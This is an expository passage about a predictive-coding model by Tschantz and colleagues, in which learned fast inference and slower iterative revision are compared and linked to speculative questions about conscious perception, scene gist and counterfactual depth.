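Like the monitored agent, the model does more work when conditions change. Tschantz and colleagues trained it on some of the digits until it needed almost no cycles, then switched to digits it had not seen, and the number of cycles rose sharply. At first the model still settled on stable beliefs about the new digits, but it classified them wrongly.

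Tschantz and colleagues only raise questions about how their model relates to awareness. Some theories hold that conscious perception depends on signals returning from higher to lower areas of the brain. If those signals do the slow revising, a perfectly familiar scene would need no revision, and awareness of it might fade. They reply that the brain never meets a completely static scene, because the eyes move and the surroundings change, so there is always some error left to correct. They add that experiments in which an image stays fixed on the retina give some indirect evidence that perception fades when the input doesn't change.

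They also ask whether conscious perception might depend on signals that carry predictions, whichever direction they travel. If so, the fast sweep in their model could contribute to experience even though it runs only once, because it carries predictions upwards. Finally, they wonder whether the sweep corresponds to experiencing the gist of a scene (the impression one gets at a glance) and the revision to experiencing its details. They tested none of these ideas.

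If the gist of a scene is conscious, then an answer compiled by learning can be part of experience before any revision. Revision would not add counterfactual depth, because it improves a belief about the present and does not compare actions. Someone who thinks that seeing a scene at a glance requires counterfactual depth would have to find that depth elsewhere, perhaps in the choice of where to look next.
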